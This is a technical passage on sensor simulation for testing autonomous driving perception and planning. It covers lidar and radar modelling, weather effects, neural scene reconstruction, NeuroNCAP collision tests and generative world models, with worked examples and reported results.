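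In *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues measured how much each detail matters to a driving system. They recorded twenty 20-second stretches of traffic on a California highway and rebuilt them in simulation with the same road and vehicles. They then ran the same detector, motion forecaster and planner on the real and the simulated lidar data.

The basic simulator used the real beam angles, built its vehicles from earlier lidar scans, and moved the vehicles during each scan. The researchers changed one feature at a time or copied information from the real scan. Agreement in the table is calculated as if the detector's output on real data were correct, so a perfect simulator would score 1 even if the detector made mistakes.

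| Simulated lidar | Detection agreement |
|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 0.77 |
| Evenly spaced beams | 0.73 |
| Purchased 3D models in place of scanned vehicles | 0.68 |
| Other vehicles frozen during each scan | 0.49 |
| Missing and misplaced points corrected from the real scan | 0.93 |

Modeling movement during a scan had the largest effect of the simulator settings. A spinning lidar takes about 0.1 s per turn, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. The car looks stretched or squashed in the scan, depending on its direction. A simulator that freezes traffic during each scan gives the detector a cleaner shape, in a slightly different place, than the real sensor would.

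Adding echoes that bounce off more than one surface, or come from both a window and whatever is behind it, also brought the simulated results substantially closer to the real ones, although these echoes made up only about 5% of the points. In one scene, leaving them out made the detector fail, and the planner then chose an unsafe path. An engineer could have mistaken this simulation error for a fault in the detector.

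Manivasagam and colleagues reached the 0.93 by removing simulated points that were absent from the real scan and replacing others with the real measurements. A tester could not expect that score for a new scene, such as one with an invented child, because there would be no real scan to copy from. The experiment also covered only highway traffic and open-loop tests, so it provides little evidence about pedestrians or about errors that build up as a car reacts.

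More recently, researchers have looked for simpler checks. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) compared CARLA's lidar with a real sensor by counting the points on a pedestrian and a vehicle as each moved away. Both sensors had 128 beams and a 40° vertical field of view. CARLA spaces its beams evenly, about 0.3° apart, while the real sensor puts 104 of them in a central band of roughly 10°, about 0.1° apart. Five or six of CARLA's beams would hit a child 1.2 m tall and 40 m away, compared with about 17 of the real sensor's if the child were within the central band.

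The researchers scored CARLA by averaging the relative error in the point count over every metre of distance and subtracting that average from 1. With the settings from the manufacturer's datasheet, CARLA scored 0.21 for the pedestrian and 0.27 for the vehicle. After they changed its source code to use the real beam angles, it scored 0.56 and 0.71. The number of points on the pedestrian was still wrong by 44% on average. Part of that error probably comes from differences between the real person and the virtual one, and each case was run only once. The method still takes little effort and can catch a badly configured lidar before anyone spends weeks testing with it.

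### Radar and its ghosts

Car radar sends out a radio signal in repeated sweeps of rising frequency. The farther away an object is, the later its echo returns and the more the echo's frequency lags behind the outgoing signal's. The radar calculates distance from this difference in frequency. Changes in the echo from one sweep to the next give the object's speed, and comparing the echo across several antennas gives its direction.

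A detailed simulator calculates the raw signal before it produces any points. *RadarTwin* (2026), built for indoor robots, follows rays through up to four bounces and adds their echoes into a signal in the same format as a real radar chip's output. The same software then processes simulated and real signals, so any quirks it has appear in both. It separates the echoes by distance and speed and keeps the peaks that stand out from the background.

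The bounces matter because they create ghost targets. Suppose a car's radar and a child are 20 m apart, and a metal barrier runs parallel to the line between them, 3 m to one side. Some of the signal bounces off the barrier on its way to the child and again on its way back. The radar calculates positions as if waves always travelled in straight lines, so it places a second child at the mirror-image position behind the barrier, about 20.9 m away and 17° to the side. The ghost also moves like a real object. If the child walks towards the barrier, the ghost walks towards it from the other side.

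A simulator that stops each ray at the first surface can't produce this ghost. Mock, Magnusson and Hertzberg (2023), in *RadaRays*, say that driving simulators such as CARLA commonly use this lidar-like method. They added reflection, refraction and scattering for a rotating radar, which reproduced real radar behaviour more accurately. *RLM* (2025) replaced CARLA's radar with C-Shenron, an add-on that models a 77 GHz car radar, to produce 879,383 frames.

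Radars on other cars also cause errors. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026) simulates a six-lane highway where several cars transmit at once, vehicles block some of the signals, and roadside walls reflect others. A test that left out the other transmitters would make the radar look more reliable in heavy traffic than it is.

### Rain, fog, snow, glare and dirt

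In CARLA, weather settings mainly affect the camera, although real weather affects every sensor. CARLA's simulated lidar signal weakens with distance and can lose points, but the heavy rain setting does not reproduce the effects of heavy rain on lidar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) therefore adds rain and fog to the lidar data with LISA, which calculates how drops weaken and scatter the beam. A tester who relies on CARLA's own weather could mistake the lack of simulated rain effects on lidar for evidence that lidar compensates for a camera impaired by rain.

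Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, added matching fog to CARLA's cameras and lidar. The dataset has 666 scenes, each in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. For the lidar they used the method of Hahner and colleagues. For each camera pixel they calculated

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−αd),

where J is the colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog and d is the distance. At 50 m visibility, a child 30 m away keeps 17% of the original colour and the fog supplies the rest. Light from the child crosses the fog only once on its way to the camera, so the loss is smaller than the lidar's. The formula also treats the fog as evenly lit, so on its own it does not produce the glow around headlamps at night, although half of the scenes take place at night.

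Panwar and colleagues left radar unchanged in fog, which hardly affects it because the waves of a 77 GHz radar are about 4 mm long and fog droplets are at most about 0.04 mm across. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* leaves radar unchanged in rain as well, citing the lack of a validated model and studies that found little effect. This is harder to defend, because raindrops can be millimetres across. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite work showing that rain can add unwanted echoes and weaken the radar signal, though radar generally copes better than cameras and lidar. A simulation that leaves radar unchanged in a downpour could therefore hide a failure.

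Other conditions need different models:

- **Snow:** Flakes are large enough to return separate lidar points and cover parts of an image. Lying snow also changes the shape and reflectivity of the ground.
- **Glare:** The renderer has to preserve how much brighter the sun is than the rest of the scene. The camera model can then spread that light through the lens and saturate the pixels. If the renderer has already reduced the sun to ordinary white, the glare will be too weak.
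- **Spray:** Droplets form a cloud behind each vehicle, so a single α for all the air is wrong. The simulator has to add up the attenuation along each beam. Five metres of spray with an α of 0.2 per metre, for example, would leave 14% of the power.
- **Dirty lenses:** Mud blocks or blurs part of the image, and water drops bend the light. Either can stay in the same place for many frames, so adding fresh random noise to each frame does not reproduce them. A smear in the wrong place could hide the child for the whole approach.

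### Checking the weather in a chamber

Researchers can check these models by comparing recordings of a known object in artificial rain or fog with a simulation of the same setup. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) uses recordings made for this purpose with a camera, a thermal camera, lidar and radar. The targets stood 10 to 112 m away. At CARISSMA, a German test facility, sprinklers supplied the rain on an outdoor track. Disdrometers measured the size and speed of the drops.

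Those measurements are necessary because the setting on a rain machine can be far from the rain it delivers. Xia and colleagues report these values from an earlier calibration project:

| Facility | Rain setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| Cerema | 17 | 19 |
| Cerema | 50 | 39 |
| Cerema | 101 | 83 |
| Cerema | 175 | 139 |

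Suppose an engineer compares a simulator set to 50 mm/h of rain with a recording from CARISSMA at the same setting. A correct simulator would seem to exaggerate the rain, because the real sensor was exposed to only 31 mm/h. If the engineer weakened the simulated rain to match the recording, every later test at 50 mm/h would be too easy.

The rain also varies from place to place. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. The rain along two of the better paths was equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of natural rain, so moving the target a short distance could change the result.

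Chamber measurements can depart even from the expected trend. In one chamber study that Xia and colleagues cite, a target lost lidar points as the rain grew heavier but regained some at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed the increase to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and where they fell. A simulator that correctly modelled natural rain at 120 mm/h would not have matched the chamber's measurements.

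### Labels at no extra cost

A simulator places every object in the scene, so it can also report where each one is. Degenstein and colleagues got the pedestrian's position from CARLA automatically in every frame, but they had to annotate the real recordings afterwards. Simulators can also provide labels that people could hardly draw by hand, such as the exact distance to every pixel and how far each pixel moves by the next frame.

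Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDriveSim*, used a commercial simulator from Parallel Domain to produce a labelled dataset. A script placed the road users and chose the weather and time of day, a renderer produced the sensor data, and a labelling program generated the ground-truth labels. The dataset has 133,780 frames in 6,689 sequences of 20 frames, across ten maps. It includes data from a simulated front camera and two simulated lidars that match the sensors in well-known real datasets, and its labels cover up to 64 classes of object and surface.

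Jadon and colleagues criticise CARLA's images as artificial and lacking detail, and designed their dataset to look more realistic. They trained a network on the dataset's lidar data to label points by class, then tested it on real scans. The network scored 28.2 out of 100, which was higher than the 20.4 it scored after training on an older synthetic dataset but far below the 60.3 it scored after training on real scans.

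The dataset is also a limited source of dangerous cases. Only 346 of its sequences, about 5%, have adverse conditions, and 82 show dusk. Each sequence is a fixed two-second recording, so it suits only open-loop tests.

Even when test designers know everything in a scene, they must decide which objects a detector should find. For example, a child completely hidden behind a van should not count as a missed detection. FogDrive labels a vehicle only if it is within 100 m and a virtual lidar returns at least five points from it. When Panwar and colleagues checked this rule against CARLA's pixel labels, it labeled at least 99% of visible vehicles within about 40 m but 87.8% overall, because distant vehicles returned too few points. If a detector correctly finds one of the unlabeled vehicles, that could be counted as a false detection.

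Because the same labels apply in clear air and in fog, a detector can be penalized in the densest fog for missing a vehicle that left almost no trace in the camera or lidar data. This scoring is useful for testing whether the whole car can cope with the fog, but it is unfair as a test of whether the detector made good use of the data it received.

### What the simulator still lacks

**3D objects.** Somebody has to make or scan every object. FogDrive leaves out pedestrians and two-wheelers, so it can't be used to test the child example. Manivasagam and colleagues bought more than 120 vehicle models, but these gave worse detection agreement than scanned vehicles. Segonne and Duthon found in their chamber that variety among the people matters too. If a simulator had only two child models, a developer would learn mostly how well the system detects those two.

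A material file made for simulating a camera is not enough for simulating lidar or radar. Two coats that look equally black to a camera can reflect a lidar's infrared light very differently, and radar responds to other material properties. *LiDARsim* (2020) attributes part of the gap between simulated and real lidar to models that ignore reflectivity and the angle at which the beam meets a surface.

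A virtual pedestrian may slide forward while repeating the same few steps. A real child slips, turns round or lets go of an adult's hand, and loose clothes change the child's outline from frame to frame. Movement also affects radar, because swinging arms and legs return echoes at several speeds, while a rigid figure returns echoes at only one.

**Computing time.** The 10,000 runs of the child example would need a million camera frames if each run lasted 5 s at 20 frames a second. At an assumed 10 s per frame, path tracing would take one computer 116 days, while a rasteriser that rendered 50 frames a second would take less than six hours. *Synset Signset Germany* used rasterisation for its robustness tests to cover more configurations. A developer could do the same for the broad search and use path tracing only for the runs where the child was detected just in time.

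## Reconstructing recorded drives and changing them

In a physics-based simulator, people have to build every street and vehicle. Test fleets have already recorded many real streets, and NVIDIA alone has published more than 300,000 20-second clips from 25 countries. Most of these recordings are uneventful, but engineers can turn one into a dangerous scenario by changing what a road user does and then computing what the car's sensors would have received.

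### Editing the data directly

The simplest method edits the recorded data directly, without building a 3D model. To add a car to a lidar scan, a program copies the car's points from another scan, places them at the same distance and angle from the sensor, and deletes the points the car would hide. It also adds the car to the ground truth. In an image, the program pastes in the car's pixels and relabels the pixels they cover.

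Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, copied cars and people from one camera image to the same place in another, so that their size would still fit the perspective. Their program rejected a paste if the object did not stand on the road, if its brightness differed too much from the spot it would cover, or if the streets in the two images receded towards different quarters of the image. Making a labelled test took about 0.6 s, while labelling one real image by hand takes more than 90 minutes on average, according to an earlier study they cite.

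The researchers made 150,000 tests from 3,433 real images, a third with an added car, a third with an added person and a third with a repainted car. They ran five segmentation systems on every test and counted a run as a failure if the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. Of the 750,000 runs, 1,210 failed: 877 with added cars, 280 with added people and 53 with repainted cars. In one failure, the system labelled a bus as a train after a person was pasted in front of it.

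Many of these were probably false alarms. The three researchers inspected every large failure and a tenth of the small ones, and rejected a test if any researcher found the image unrealistic. For the system with the most failures, they rejected 43% of the small failures they inspected and about half of the large ones. Some cars had the wrong perspective or sat on top of a pedestrian, and none of the added objects had a shadow.

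The threshold also works better for large objects than for small ones. A child 20 m away, 32 pixels high and perhaps 12 wide, fills about 0.04% of a 1,280 × 720 pixel image. Missing the child could lower a system's score by far less than one percentage point.

Removing an object is harder than adding one because the area it covered has to be filled in. Woodlief and colleagues tried a program that paints in a plausible background, but it left visible distortions, and nobody knew the correct labels for the painted area. Edited images also work only for open-loop tests, because a closed-loop test needs views from new positions.

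### Fitting a 3D scene

A neural reconstruction is a 3D scene, fitted to recorded sensor data, that a program can use to render new views. The program has to treat moving objects separately, because a passing car would otherwise leave a smear along its route. It puts a 3D box around each moving vehicle in every frame and fits the vehicle inside its box, as if the vehicle had stood still while the camera moved around it. It fits everything else as the static scene.

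Misplaced boxes around vehicles blur them in the reconstruction. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *HUGSIM*, a simulator built from camera images alone. They added errors to correct boxes, then let the program adjust the boxes to match the recording. At a medium level of error, adjusting the boxes freely left them further from their true positions than before. When the program also had to keep each vehicle moving as a wheeled vehicle can, without sideways jumps, the position error fell to about a third of its starting value.

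There are two main ways to store the scene. A **neural radiance field**, or NeRF, stores it in a neural network. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density, which is near zero in air and high at a wall. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight through that pixel, queries the network at many points along it and mixes the colours. During fitting, the program compares the result with the recorded pixel and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After doing this for very many pixels, it can render the street from new positions.

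**3D Gaussian splatting** replaces the network with millions of soft-edged ellipsoids. Each has a centre μ, a size along three axes, an orientation, a peak opacity a and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. The opacity at a point x is

G(x) = a · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where the matrix Σ contains the size and orientation. At one standard deviation from the centre, the opacity is 61% of its peak, and at two it is 14%. The renderer flattens the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts them by distance and mixes their colours.

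Splatting is much faster because the renderer doesn't have to query a network along every line of sight. On the same graphics card, HUGSIM rendered 89 frames a second, while NeuRAD, a NeRF-based renderer, rendered 2.6. At those speeds, the million frames in the child example would take about three hours with HUGSIM and more than four days with NeuRAD.

Both methods mix colours with the same formula. If the elements along a line of sight are numbered from the nearest, and element i has colour cᵢ and opacity aᵢ, the pixel's colour is

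C = Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢ · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aᵢ₋₁).

Each element contributes only as much as the elements in front of it let through. Suppose a small error in the fitting leaves a stray pale speck in the air and makes a child's black coat partly transparent. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Element | Distance | Brightness | Opacity | Share of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray speck | 5 m | 200 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
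| Black coat | 20 m | 20 | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Lit wall | 30 m | 120 | 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |

The pixel's brightness is 0.20 × 200 + 0.56 × 20 + 0.24 × 120 = 80, while a real camera would have recorded about 20. Just beside the coat, the speck and the wall give 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 120 = 136. The difference between coat and wall has shrunk from 100 to 56, which makes the child harder to detect than in reality, so a missed detection here could be due to the rendering error rather than a fault in the detector.

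A simulator can use the same shares to calculate the distance for a lidar beam: 0.20 × 5 + 0.56 × 20 + 0.24 × 30 = 19.4 m. That is only 0.6 m off, even though the scene contains a speck that never existed and a coat that light passes through. Zhou and colleagues had this problem with road surfaces, where misplaced ellipsoids still produced distances that looked right. They solved it by forcing neighbouring pieces of road to lie nearly flat.

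Once the vehicles are separate, a tester can delete one, send it along a new path or insert one from elsewhere. The tester chooses where the vehicle goes, so its position in the ground truth is exact. *UniSim* describes a simulator that allows these edits to camera and lidar data from a single recorded drive. HUGSIM renders only camera images, so it can't test a system that also needs lidar or radar.

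### NeuroNCAP

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used NeuRAD to turn ordinary drives into collision tests inspired by Euro NCAP's. They chose 14 drives of about 20 s from nuScenes, removed all the moving road users from each, and put one vehicle back, either stopped in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. If the car under test kept its speed and steering, the two would collide after about 4 s. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

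A run without a collision scored 5. A run with a collision scored 4 × (1 − vᵢ/vᵣ), or zero if that was negative, where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. A car that halved the impact speed therefore scored 2.

The researchers tested UniAD and VAD, two learned systems that turn camera images into a planned path and report the objects they detect. They ran each system with and without a correction step that bends the path away from detected objects. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that used the same detections to brake for anything less than 2 s ahead and within 2 m of the car's centre line.

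| Driver | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

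The braking rule hit every oncoming vehicle because braking alone doesn't get a car out of the way. But it avoided more than 90% of the stationary vehicles, using detections from the same systems that crashed into most of them. Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the planning was at fault. Their argument is strong, but it doesn't fully rule out rendering errors as a cause. The planners work from learned features rather than the list of detected objects, so a rendering error could disturb the plan without affecting the detections.

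Later systems have done better. The video-trained system in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) scored 2.38 in the head-on scenarios, compared with 1.44 for the corrected VAD and at most 1.85 for the braking rule.

### Do detectors respond to rendered frames as they do to real ones?

Ljungbergh and colleagues also ran both systems on the 14 original drives, first with the recorded images and then with rendered copies. UniAD's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.490 on the real images and 0.489 on the rendered ones. VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. They left out pedestrians, which their renderer could not model.

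These figures are encouraging, but they compare averages. A detector could miss one car in the real frames and a different car in the rendered frames and still score the same on both. The agreement measure that Manivasagam and colleagues used for lidar would reveal this because it compares the two outputs directly. The rendered copies also followed the recorded route, where the reconstruction had the most data.

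The edited scenes had no real images to compare against, so the researchers measured how often each system detected the inserted vehicle. They counted any detection that overlapped the vehicle or lay within 2 m of its centre. In the head-on scenarios, UniAD detected the vehicle 97% of the time at 15 to 25 m but only 83% of the time at 5 to 15 m. A nearer car should be easier to detect, so the drop may be due to the visible rendering errors that the researchers report on very close objects.

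Developers can also try to make perception models tolerate rendering errors. *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving* (Lindstrom, 2024) explores ways to do this without making the models worse on real data. This could make simulated results easier to trust, but only if the retrained model is the one that goes into the car.

### Newer simulators

In NeuroNCAP the other vehicle follows a fixed path, whereas HUGSIM adds drivers that react. Its most aggressive driver predicts where the car under test is heading, compares many paths its own vehicle could physically follow, and favours those that come closest to the car without hitting anyone else. Zhou and colleagues used more than 70 drives from four datasets to build over 400 scenarios, from easy to extreme.

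Zhou and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and a third system, and all three had trouble even with some easy scenarios, where the other vehicles mostly stood still or repeated their recorded movements. VAD was trained on nuScenes and did particularly badly on the other three datasets. Two of those supplied only three of the six camera views it expects, but the third supplied all six, so missing views can't fully explain the poor results. Zhou and colleagues suspect that VAD had adapted too closely to nuScenes. Differences in rendering quality between the datasets may also have contributed.

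NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim comes with more than 900 reconstructed scenarios. Its default renderer, NuRec, converts driving logs into Gaussian splatting scenes, as NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes. In its announcement of AlpaSim, NVIDIA calls the sensor data realistic but gives no figure for how well detections on real and rendered frames agree.

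Researchers already use AlpaSim to compare driving systems. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) reports a test on 60 scenarios of about 20 s each. By the formula for failure-free miles, 60 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, and only for similar situations. The researchers fine-tuned their system on 20,000 collected frames before the test. If those frames came from the simulator, the system may have learned some of the renderer's quirks.

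Testing in a second simulator is a partial check on this. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driving system, and tests it in three simulators: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. It collects closed-loop driving data only in AlpaSim, so tests in the other two can show whether the system handles unfamiliar renderers.

In the AlpaSim tests of *Lao Siji*, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. If the car under test brakes harder than the recording car did, a vehicle behind it may therefore hit it, where a real driver would have slowed down. Counting that collision against the system would be a false alarm.

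*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which researchers keep AlpaSim, the driving system and the starting conditions the same and replace only the NuRec renderer with a generative model. If the car then drives differently, at least one of the renderers is misleading, but identical driving doesn't rule out an error they share.

### Where reconstructions fail

**Views far from the recorded path.** Zhou and colleagues rendered the road with and without their flat-road rule. Without the rule, the images matched real frames along the recorded route slightly better (28.0 dB against 27.4 dB on a standard image-similarity measure). But when the camera moved sideways, as in a lane change, the images made without the rule looked less like real photographs (a distance score of 0.249 against 0.196, where lower is better). A team that chose its renderer by how well it reproduced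 the recording would therefore have picked the worse one for testing a swerve.

A car that only brakes stays on the recorded path and reaches each point later than the recording car did, so most of its views of the static scene are close to recorded ones. Reconstructions should therefore be more reliable for testing braking than for testing steering. But the images get worse in the last few metres before an impact, when a late detection matters most, because the recording car never came that close to the other vehicle.

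**Unseen sides.** A recording may show an oncoming car only from the front and left. Ljungbergh and colleagues filled in the other side by mirroring the visible one, which works for most bodywork but would also mirror lettering or an open door. Zhou and colleagues inserted vehicles from a set of more than 100 photographed from all sides. These looked better from random angles than vehicles taken from the drives.

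An inserted vehicle seems to float if it has no shadow, so HUGSIM puts a soft dark patch underneath it, assuming that the sun is directly overhead. With the sun 10° above the horizon, though, a car 1.5 m high would cast a shadow about 8.5 m long. Deleting a parked car can leave its shadow behind, because the fitted scene treats the shadow as part of the road's colour. For the same reason, it is hard to turn a recording of a dry afternoon into a rainy dusk, and Ljungbergh and colleagues list rain among the conditions that their renderer can't reproduce accurately.

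NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM both treat moving objects as rigid, which works poorly for people. A child's legs are in a different position in every frame, so fitting one rigid shape to all the frames produces a blur. Ljungbergh and colleagues left pedestrians out of their scenarios for this reason, and neither simulator can yet reproduce the child example convincingly. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a model that can change shape over time. Even with such a model, if the recorded child only walked along the pavement, the tester would need another source for how that child would turn, bend down or run.

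### Filling in what the car never saw

Suppose the recording car drove past a parked van, but the car under test swerves 3 m to the left. A strip of pavement behind the van is now in view that no camera recorded, so the reconstruction has a hole or a smear there.

An image generator, such as a diffusion model, can repair the view. The program renders the scene from the new position, and the generator replaces the damaged parts with plausible content based on its training on other streets. The program can then add the repaired image to the recorded ones and fit the 3D scene again, so later renderings include the new pavement. *UniSim* uses a different kind of network to complete unseen regions. Zhou and colleagues warn that diffusion models slow the fitting down and can make views inconsistent with one another. A bin that appears in one repaired view but not the next may end up half-transparent,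 like the coat in the worked example.

Even a flawless repair can't show what was actually behind a van. The generator paints an empty pavement because pavements behind vans are usually empty, but the real one may have had a child on it. Lambertenghi and colleagues class every rendered image as synthetic, including those learned from real recordings. However, a tester can compare a rendering with the recorded frames only where a camera recorded the surface, which excludes the filled part.

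The filled part can also cause scoring errors. If the generator paints something that resembles a pedestrian, the ground truth has no label for it, so a detector that reports a person there is marked as making a false detection. A team could save a mask of the filled pixels with each frame and exclude any result that depends on them. It could also repeat the run with several different fillings. If the car brakes for the child with only some of them, the result depends on scenery the generator invented.

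## Generating scenes with image and video models

A reconstruction starts from a street that a car has already driven down. An image or video model can generate a street that doesn't exist, with a child, a snowstorm or an elephant in it, because it has learned what such things look like from millions of pictures. But the result may not match what the tester asked for, which would make the ground truth wrong too.

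### From noise to an image

Most of these models use diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. During training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε.

As t increases, ā_t falls from almost 1, where the image is nearly clean, to almost 0, where only noise is left. A neural network receives the noisy image and estimates the noise. The program stores the noise it adds, so it can measure the error in the estimate and adjust the network to reduce it.

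To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network's estimate ε̂ implies a clean image

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √ā_t.

The program mixes this image with slightly less noise than before and repeats the step, often dozens of times.

Suppose a pixel has a true value of 0.6, its noise is 0.5 and ā_t is 0.36. The noisy pixel is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.76. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the implied clean value is (0.76 − 0.32)/0.6 ≈ 0.73, off by 0.13. Near the end of generation, when ā_t is 0.96, the same error in the noise estimate would shift the pixel by only 0.02. The early steps determine the rough layout, and the later ones add detail. Different starting noise gives a different image, so ten runs of one request for a scene with a child produce ten different children.

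To save computing time, many models work on a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, shrinks each side by a factor of eight. The child in the running example is about 32 pixels high and 12 wide at 20 m, so in the compressed image the child is about 4 cells high and 1.5 wide, which is small enough for the model to easily smear or lose.

### Steering the generator

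A text prompt changes the noise estimate. At each step the program runs the network with and without the text and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂_without + s · (ε̂_with − ε̂_without).

A larger text guidance scale s makes the image follow the text more closely, but it can damage the rest of the scene. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that too high a text guidance scale can change the shape of the road. If the setting that preserves the original image is too strong, the requested change may hardly appear.

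Text is too vague to put a child exactly 20 m away, so testers add a picture as a guide. A layout shows the lane lines and a box for each road user, drawn from the camera's position. A depth map gives the distance to every visible surface, which also fixes the child's outline. An edge map keeps the outlines of an existing image but does not give distances. The network learns to follow these guides from training images paired with them, so it usually puts a person where the layout has a pedestrian's box, but this is not guaranteed.

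A driving action can control the generator directly or through the layout. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the British developer Wayve whose inputs include the car's speed and the curvature of its path. NVIDIA's OmniDreams works through the layout, using a simulator that moves the car and redraws the lanes and boxes from its new position. If the car brakes, the child's box grows more slowly in the frame, and the generated child should too.

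### Editing the frames of a simulator

The least ambitious use of diffusion is to change the look of an existing image. Baresi and colleagues used three methods to change the weather, season and surroundings in camera images from a driving simulator. Instruction editing applies a command such as "change season to autumn" to the whole image. Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. The third method inpaints and then reworks the whole image, guided by an edge map, so the old and new parts fit together.

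The simulator still calculates how the car moves, so a collision or a drift off the road follows ordinary physics. But it uses the physics of the original scene, so if the generator covers a dry street in snow, the tyres grip as if the street were still dry.

Diffusion models take seconds to generate each image, and consecutive frames can look drastically different, so a child's coat might change colour 20 times a second. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a faster network on the diffusion model's images and used that network during the simulated drives, which added only 2% to the simulation time. In 108 simulations, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions. Some of those failures may be due to the generator's visual style rather than the new weather.

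The inpainting mask protects pixels of the class "road". The child in the example stands on the road but belongs to a different class, so the unchanged method would paint over the child. A tester could protect the child's pixels too, but then the child, who is the focus of the test, would keep the simulator's original appearance while everything around looked like a photograph.

To add an animal, the tester has the generator repaint only a chosen region of the road. The region serves as a rough label for the animal's position, though the generator may put a smaller animal in one corner of it. In a video, the animal must also move and appear larger as the car approaches, and a world model is better suited to that.

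### Generating the next observation

A world model generates what the sensors would receive next, given past observations and an action. With o for an observation and a for an action, it samples from

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ).

The model generates each new frame from earlier ones, including those it generated itself, so the car under test can steer into views that nobody recorded. Errors also carry over. If a child's coat turns from black to grey in one frame, it may stay grey in the next frames.

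*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes this loop. The model receives a first image, a text prompt, a layout and a memory of earlier frames. It generates several frames, the driving system responds to them, and the simulator updates the layout. The training data came from about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries.

The single-camera version generates frames in chunks of 8 and the four-camera version in chunks of 16, which last 0.27 s and 0.53 s at 30 frames a second. The car has to keep to its planned path until the next chunk starts, because a change halfway through would invalidate images the model has already generated. If the child appears just after the start of a 16-frame chunk, the car covers about 7.4 m before it can react. This delay could alone cause a collision, since it uses up nearly all of the 0.57 s available in the child example. NVIDIA wants to shorten the chunks and eventually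 generate one frame at a time.

Quality also declines during a run. NVIDIA split 20-second generated videos into four parts and compared each part's visual statistics with those of real driving videos, using a distance called FVD (lower is better). FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. It had reached 409.2 at an earlier training stage, so the problem is shrinking. For now, testers should probably place the critical event, such as a child stepping out, early in the run.

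### What Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA measured

Waymo (2026) announced its World Model in February. It adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the model generates 720p video at 24 frames a second that stays consistent for minutes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the format of its own sensors.

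Engineers can control the scene in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the layout, including the roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can also use language to change the weather and time of day or to describe a whole scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

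The model can also convert ordinary video, such as dashcam footage, into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the most realistic and factual results because the scene existed. That is reasonable for what the dashcam filmed, but a single forward-facing camera doesn't record the view behind the car or any lidar data, so the model must generate both.

Waymo published demonstrations but no benchmark results. It says its model stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where Gaussian splatting breaks down, but gives no measurements. It also doesn't report detection rates on generated and real data, which a safety engineer would need most.

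Wayve has made somewhat more specific claims for GAIA-3, released in December 2025. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. It can generate dangerous variations of a scene, show a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would see it, and change a scene's appearance to test robustness. Wayve says that simulated results closely match real driving and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold. The fivefold fall is hard to interpret without the original rejection rate, because a fall from 50% to 10% would leave a serious problem, while a fall from 5% to 1% might be acceptable. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety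 evaluation.

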